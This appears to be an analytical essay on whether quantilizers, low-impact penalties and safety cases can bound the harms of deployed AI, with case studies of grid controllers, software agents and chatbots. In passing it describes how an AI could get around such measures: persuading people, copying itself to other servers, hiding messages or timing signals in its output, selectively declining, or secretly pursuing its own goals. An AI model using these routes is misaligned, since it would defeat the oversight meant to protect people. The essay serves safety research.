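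The base distribution also has to be safe in the setting where the AI will work. *BEAVER* (2025) computes certified bounds on how often language models produce risky output. Given prompts designed to extract private information, five models were tested, and in at least 42 percent of contexts each had more than a 10 percent chance of revealing an address from a leaked set of emails. Multiplying a chance that high by 100 leaves no guarantee, even if the same model almost never leaks anything to ordinary users.

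*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data to limit how much more often a new policy can take an action than a safe policy would. The method takes records of the safe policy's actions, notes which ones broke a safety rule, and weights each by the ratio of the new policy's probability of taking that action to the safe policy's. This gives an estimate of the new policy's risk before deployment. The method then looks for the loosest cap on the ratio that keeps the estimated risk within the user's tolerance, after correcting for limited data. The guarantee assumes that the world keeps responding to actions in the same way, and it covers only recorded violations. For any other harm, the cap still limits the increase, but the developer doesn't know how often that harm happens under the safe policy.

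That may be tolerable if the base distribution describes something society already lives with. For example, nobody has a full list of the harms that human financial advisers cause, but society can evidently survive the current total, though it might not survive a hundred times as much.

### Sudoku

The formula that limits the probability of rare catastrophes also limits the probability of rare successes. *renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a person and an AI that can both solve Sudoku, but by different methods. The AI can't reproduce the person's method, so when it imitates the person, it usually fills in the grid incorrectly. If its imitation is right one time in a million, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ solves the puzzle at most one time in ten thousand, even though the AI knows how to solve it.

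The constraint can't separate a disease cure that no human expert would think of from a catastrophe that no human expert would cause, because both have a tiny probability under the base distribution. Developers can widen that distribution to include more unusual actions, but they then have to show that those actions are safe.

Even on easier tasks, the gains may be modest. Carey trained quantilizers on human play in three simulated games, each with a flawed score. In all three, they did better than an AI that maximized the flawed score. They did clearly better than plain imitation in only one, and then only when they learned from the best 1 percent of games; in the other two, they did somewhat worse. The experiments were small and only approximated quantilizers, so they are weak evidence about what a modern system could achieve.

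### Exempting the message

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest roughly the reverse, a constraint that covers everything except the output. Their AI sends a message $O$, and if the AI is off, another device sends a random message instead. The penalty then compares only worlds in which the message is the same:

$$R = \max_c \big|\Pr(c \mid X, O) - \Pr(c \mid \neg X, O)\big|,$$

where, as before, $X$ means that the AI is on and $c$ is one combination of values of the listed variables. Whatever the message itself causes happens on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. If the AI also copies itself to another server, that happens only on one side, so it adds to the penalty if it disturbs the listed variables.

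This would help with the side effects of computing, which a limit on outputs ignores. But it doesn't restrict what the message says, which is why Armstrong and Levinstein call the channel unsafe. The AI in the headphones could give its persuasive speech without penalty. Naiff and Goel note that an AI can get around some impact measures by convincing a person to act on its behalf, and they leave open what an AI restricted to answering questions could do.

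Armstrong and Levinstein's next proposal restricts the message indirectly. Suppose the AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and if the AI is off, a random device picks one. A year later, the owners announce whether the chosen stock did better than all the others. The AI is penalized for differences between the world where it is on and the announcement is good, and the world where it is off and the random device picked the best stock by luck. The AI can therefore make its owners rich, but only in a way that resembles ordinary luck.

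The random device succeeds one time in a thousand. Any harm is therefore at most 1,000 times more likely among its successful picks than among all its picks, which is the quantilizer's bound with $q = 0.001$. If a random pick leads to a market crash one time in a million, a successful pick does so at most one time in a thousand. But the AI has to match the world where the device succeeds only in the listed variables, so the probability of a harm that leaves those variables unchanged can exceed this bound.

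## What would justify the premises for a deployed AI?

Every bound so far, including the ones on outputs, depends on assumptions about the environment where the AI will be deployed. A company that wants to rely on a bound has to convince others, such as a regulator, that the assumptions hold for its product. Companies in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries usually do this with a safety case.

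### Writing the assumptions down

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that the risks of using a system for a particular purpose in a particular environment are acceptably low. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the UK nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format with claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the battery cannot overheat". Evidence is material such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Many safety cases also list assumptions, which the argument needs but doesn't prove, and defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail.

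For a low-impact constraint, the main claim would be that the AI changes the unmodeled variables only a little. The argument would combine the earlier inequalities:

$$W(U) \le \delta_W + L(\varepsilon + 2\eta).$$

The verifier's proof supplies only $\varepsilon$, the change in the model. The safety case needs separate evidence for the leak $\delta_W$, the Lipschitz constant $L$ and the model error $\eta$. It also has to explain why the distance $W$ would register the harms people care about. If there is no evidence for one of these, the safety case should list it as an assumption so that a reviewer can challenge it.

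A world model can have its own assurance case. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, are building one for a simulation of UK airspace in which researchers train and test AI air traffic controllers. Its main claim is that the simulation is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses. It also states what the simulation can leave out. The simulated airspace starts at 19,500 feet, so the modelers can generally ignore drones and helicopters, and they include military aircraft only where these affect civil traffic. Stating these exclusions lets other people challenge them, for example by pointing to a drone that flies at 20,000 feet. Keane and colleagues don't yet say they have established the main claim, and describe their work as a map of the evidence they still need.

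Accurate predictions are not enough for such a case. Zou (2026) points out in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without learning what happens to a given car when its visibility gets worse. The leak also concerns an intervention, namely switching the AI on.

Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for advanced AI tend to argue that a finished system is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout the design, and tests are only one step in the argument for their safety. By that standard, searching for bypass routes and finding none is weak evidence that the leak is small, much weaker than having built the system without any.

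### A controller for part of a power grid

Suppose an AI decides how much power the solar farms and batteries in one district feed into the grid. The boundary variables are the settings it chooses and the resulting voltages and power flows. The unmodeled variables include everything plugged into the grid and everyone who depends on it.

The model of the boundary variables can have very good support, because the physics is well understood and grids record their own disturbances. *Causal Discovery for Resiliency-Prioritized Transmission Expansion Planning in Power Systems* (2026) accepts a grid model only if it reproduces the voltages and frequencies that instruments recorded during real events. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), however, found no model of a particular data center that anyone had successfully checked against an independent measured disturbance. Of the 33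 combinations of model and phenomenon with any evidence, 25 involved no electrical measurement. Grid operators require such checks for generators, but the procedures the review examined had no equivalent for data centers.

The evidence also has to be independent of the AI. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) simulated a safety gate that checks an AI's proposals against a physical model of the grid. When the gate used the same corrupted data as the AI, it approved most of the unsafe proposals. When it also used readings from independent meters, it approved few of them. The improved guarantee covers only the places that have an independent meter.

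Xia also makes part of the requested change and compares the measured effect on the grid with the predicted one. This directly checks continuity near the grid's present state. It gives little evidence about states further from the present one, where protective equipment may disconnect a line or a factory at a fixed threshold.

The best argument for continuity outside the electrical network is experience. Voltages constantly vary within a permitted band, 5 percent either way in the US standard that Xia uses, and society copes. This resembles the 80-decibel limit, and I find it fairly convincing for ordinary variation. It is less convincing for an AI that chooses its changes, because a coordinated pattern across thousands of batteries may never have occurred before.

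If the controller can only output settings, engineers can check that it has no other way to act. But many proposed systems use a language model that also explains its proposals to human operators, and the explanation is a bypass route, since it can affect the world other than through the settings. There is certain to be a hidden common cause, because weather affects both the demand for power and people's health. The designers can add the weather to the model. They can also simulate each day with and without the AI and compare the two results, but this only accounts for hidden causes that the simulation includes.

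Even inside the grid, the list of modeled harms can be incomplete. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) presents an AI controller whose safety checks cover grid frequency and equipment overheating but not voltage collapse. According to *Power System CBFs* (2026), researchers have formally verified the voltages and stability of a standard 30-node test network, but none of the studies it reviews verifies a grid together with a safety filter that intervenes in real time.

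### A software agent behind a fixed interface

The premise of no bypass route has the best support when an agent can only read files in one folder and call approved tools, because containment verification applies to such an agent if all its effects go through the interface. Restricting what the agent reads also gives some protection against hidden common causes. The model of the interface can be exact, but it is still an assumption that the real configuration matches the model, and in Anthropic's misconfigured tests it did not.

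Continuity fails badly for software. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes two accidents that didn't involve AI. In July 2024, one faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated 2 billion dollars or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over 460 million dollars. If the boundary variable is the number of changes accepted that day, each accident resulted from a difference of one.

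So a developer of such an agent shouldn't rely on small changes. The developer can instead forbid particular effects, such as writing outside the folder. This requires neither continuity nor a measure of distance, but it doesn't protect against effects that nobody thought to forbid.

The evidence can also become outdated. Lee and colleagues note that many products are built on a language model that another company maintains and may change without notice. Test results for the old model may not apply to the new one, though a proof that holds for any action the model might take would still be valid.

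### A public chatbot

A chatbot's interface is even simpler, since it only outputs text, but that text can go to anyone and be about anything. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that a reply might end up on social media, in a political speech or in an email to a stranger, so a modeler can't tell whose minds to model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, similarly note that developers of general-purpose systems can't anticipate the specific hazards if they don't know the context of use.

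For a chatbot, the premise that no effects bypass the boundary variable is plausible only if that variable is the complete text, and no useful chatbot can keep its text close to a baseline of silence. Users' circumstances affect both what they ask and what happens to them afterward, and the chatbot adapts to what they reveal. Nobody has a theory of how sharply people respond to arguments, or a measure of distance between texts that corresponds to harm.

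Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the general approach but agrees that it isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. A limit relative to a trusted source of text avoids most of these premises, if the developer can find a source that is safe enough.

| Premise | Grid controller | Software agent | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bypass route | Supported by inspection if it outputs only settings; false if it also writes to operators | Supported by proof for the listed actions; sealed computer partly assumed | False for a summary of the text; plausible for the complete text, which rules out a useful chatbot |
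| No hidden common cause | Supported for causes in the model, such as weather; otherwise assumed | Partly supported by restricting what it reads | False |
| Continuity | Supported by physics and small trials near normal operation; otherwise assumed | False | Only assumed |
| Matching distance | Supported for listed harms, such as excess voltage; otherwise assumed | Unnecessary for forbidden effects; otherwise none known | None known |
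| Correct model | Supported by recorded disturbances where these exist | Supported by proof for the interface; configuration assumed | No adequate model of listeners |

Most of the support in the table is for variables and effects that someone has listed. A catch-all is meant to cover the rest, but even for the grid controller, the justification for it depends on an argument from experience.

### Can anyone build a good enough world model?

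Dickson argues that a proof is only ever about symbols, not the physical world. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers had a guarantee that bugs in the onboard software wouldn't make it fail, but no guarantee that it would land safely. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, adds in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated. A developer who proves something about a world model therefore still has to show that the model matches reality. Other critics say that chaos makes an accurate model impossible even in principle.

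Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies to this. All three are somewhat convincing, but they support screening off much less than they support the variables in the model.

One reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Ammann explains that a model can be correct without being exact, for example if it predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Such a model allows for everything that could really happen and some things that couldn't. This is a good answer to the problem of chaos, since a weather model can allow for every possible storm.

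It works less well for a route that nobody has thought of. The critics had said that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann answers that to show that a virus can't infect people, you only have to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. For infection, that is a sensible way to be cautious, and it would wrongly reject only some useful sequences, such as certain gene therapies. But Dickson had already noted that a sequence could also do harm if someone inserted it directly into a cell by gene editing. However cautiously you model the cell surface, the model doesn't cover a route that bypasses it. (Steve Omohundro, another author of the framework paper, wrote in a comment that he had something simpler in mind, a machine that makes only sequences on an approved list.)

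A developer could instead estimate the probability of having missed a route. If the developer is 99 percent sure of having missed none, they still can't guarantee a risk below 1 percent, because the leak through a missed route could be as large as 1. To meet the threshold of one in ten thousand in Dalrymple's sample specification, the developer would have to be 99.99 percent sure. Nothing in the model can justify that confidence, and the history of evolved circuits and subliminal learning is a reason to doubt it.

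Ammann has a more specific answer for messages hidden in an AI's output. The verifier could demand a proof that the AI's solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, so it communicates at most one bit. This would close the bypass route for hidden messages, although a commenter pointed out that the AI could still signal in other ways, such as by how long it takes to answer. But limiting information doesn't limit the size of the effect, since one bit is enough to open a dam's gate. Hidden common causes also remain, because an AI that detects something the model leaves out could decline at exactly the moments when declining does damage.

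Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that the worst scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans reliably. If the world is predictable enough for that, they argue, it is predictable enough for someone to build a sufficiently accurate model. This is a fair point about deliberate plans to seize power, but it shows only that an adequate model could exist, not that the developers' model contains the variables the plan uses. The AI may know more than they do. The reply also doesn't apply to accidents, such as a car soaking pedestrians or ChatGPT spreading the word "delve", because they involve no plan. Unforeseen side effects like these are a large part of the reason for wanting a catch-all.

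Every strategy for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, but some strategies assume less than others. This weakens the remaining reply, that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure a specification, it is presumably impossible to ensure it at all. A quantilizer limits the risk of unknown harms without a model of how they happen, although it needs a safe base distribution. Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world models from 0 to 5, and the highest level has no world model, only specifications that must hold in every possible world. A proof that a framework blocks forbidden actions is close to that level. Screening off is a much larger assumption, because it covers everything outside the model.

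The two sides disagree more about how much the approach matters than about where it works. Ammann thinks it is best suited to well-understood domains without much chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains, where individual people's actions average out. Hatfield-Dodds replied that advocates describe closed domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but near-future AI in general when arguing that it is important. He called the approach "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration project.

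Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an automatic emergency brake. It needs only a simple sensor and a simple model of how the car moves, so engineers can already give strong assurance for a narrow purpose, such as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. The brake can still cause a rear-end collision with a car that its model leaves out.

### A change of direction at Safeguarded AI

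The UK's Safeguarded AI program set out in 2024 to provide the kind of demonstrations Hatfield-Dodds wanted, with advanced AI doing useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview from November 2025, Dalrymple explained that the program had stopped selecting a team to develop specialized AI for its workflow. Frontier models were improving faster than he had expected, so many of the necessary capabilities would probably arrive anyway. The program would instead broaden its mathematical tools beyond controlling physical systems to uses such as software and hardware verification. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure.

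The May 2026 thesis says that 18 million pounds originally meant for training AI models went to this work. It gives two reasons for the new direction: AI was progressing quickly, and international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers had become less likely. The program would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient. It is starting with cybersecurity and hopes to expand to areas such as energy and transport as the tools mature.

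Neither document says the program changed because its leaders had lost confidence in world models, and neither mentions screening off or continuity as a reason. The change is therefore not evidence against the premises, but it does move the early work closer to the middle column of the table, where engineers build the system they prove things about.

The thesis also observes that as proofs get easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then have to audit carefully. It includes funding for tools that reveal hidden assumptions and counterexamples. For a catch-all, the assumption that most needs auditing is the one about everything the model omits, and a tool that searches only the model for counterexamples will miss any that lie outside it.

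### The closest published case

No deployed AI seems to have a published argument for these premises. The nearest thing is probably Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which argues that the model isn't capable of causing severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The safety case doesn't use a low-impact constraint, but it relies on a claim about which routes lead to harm, namely that a misaligned AI would need both awareness of its situation and the stealth of a top human expert. It argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

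The external review praised the case for being unusually explicit but found little support for this claim. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe damage. In response, the reviewers cited CrowdStrike and Knight Capital, where ordinary mistakes caused severe damage.

The reviewers also found no published model of the system or its surroundings. The case covers "internal deployment", which could mean either a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

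Listing open doubts would be a start. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) does this in an example safety case, with a table of doubts it calls defeaters. One is that an AI may use strategies no human would, so comparing it with a human may understate the risk. The paper leaves some defeaters unresolved to show where the case needs more evidence. Developers' own policies can be vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks on this point because the developer's framework acknowledges that safety cases need many assumptions but doesn't state them.
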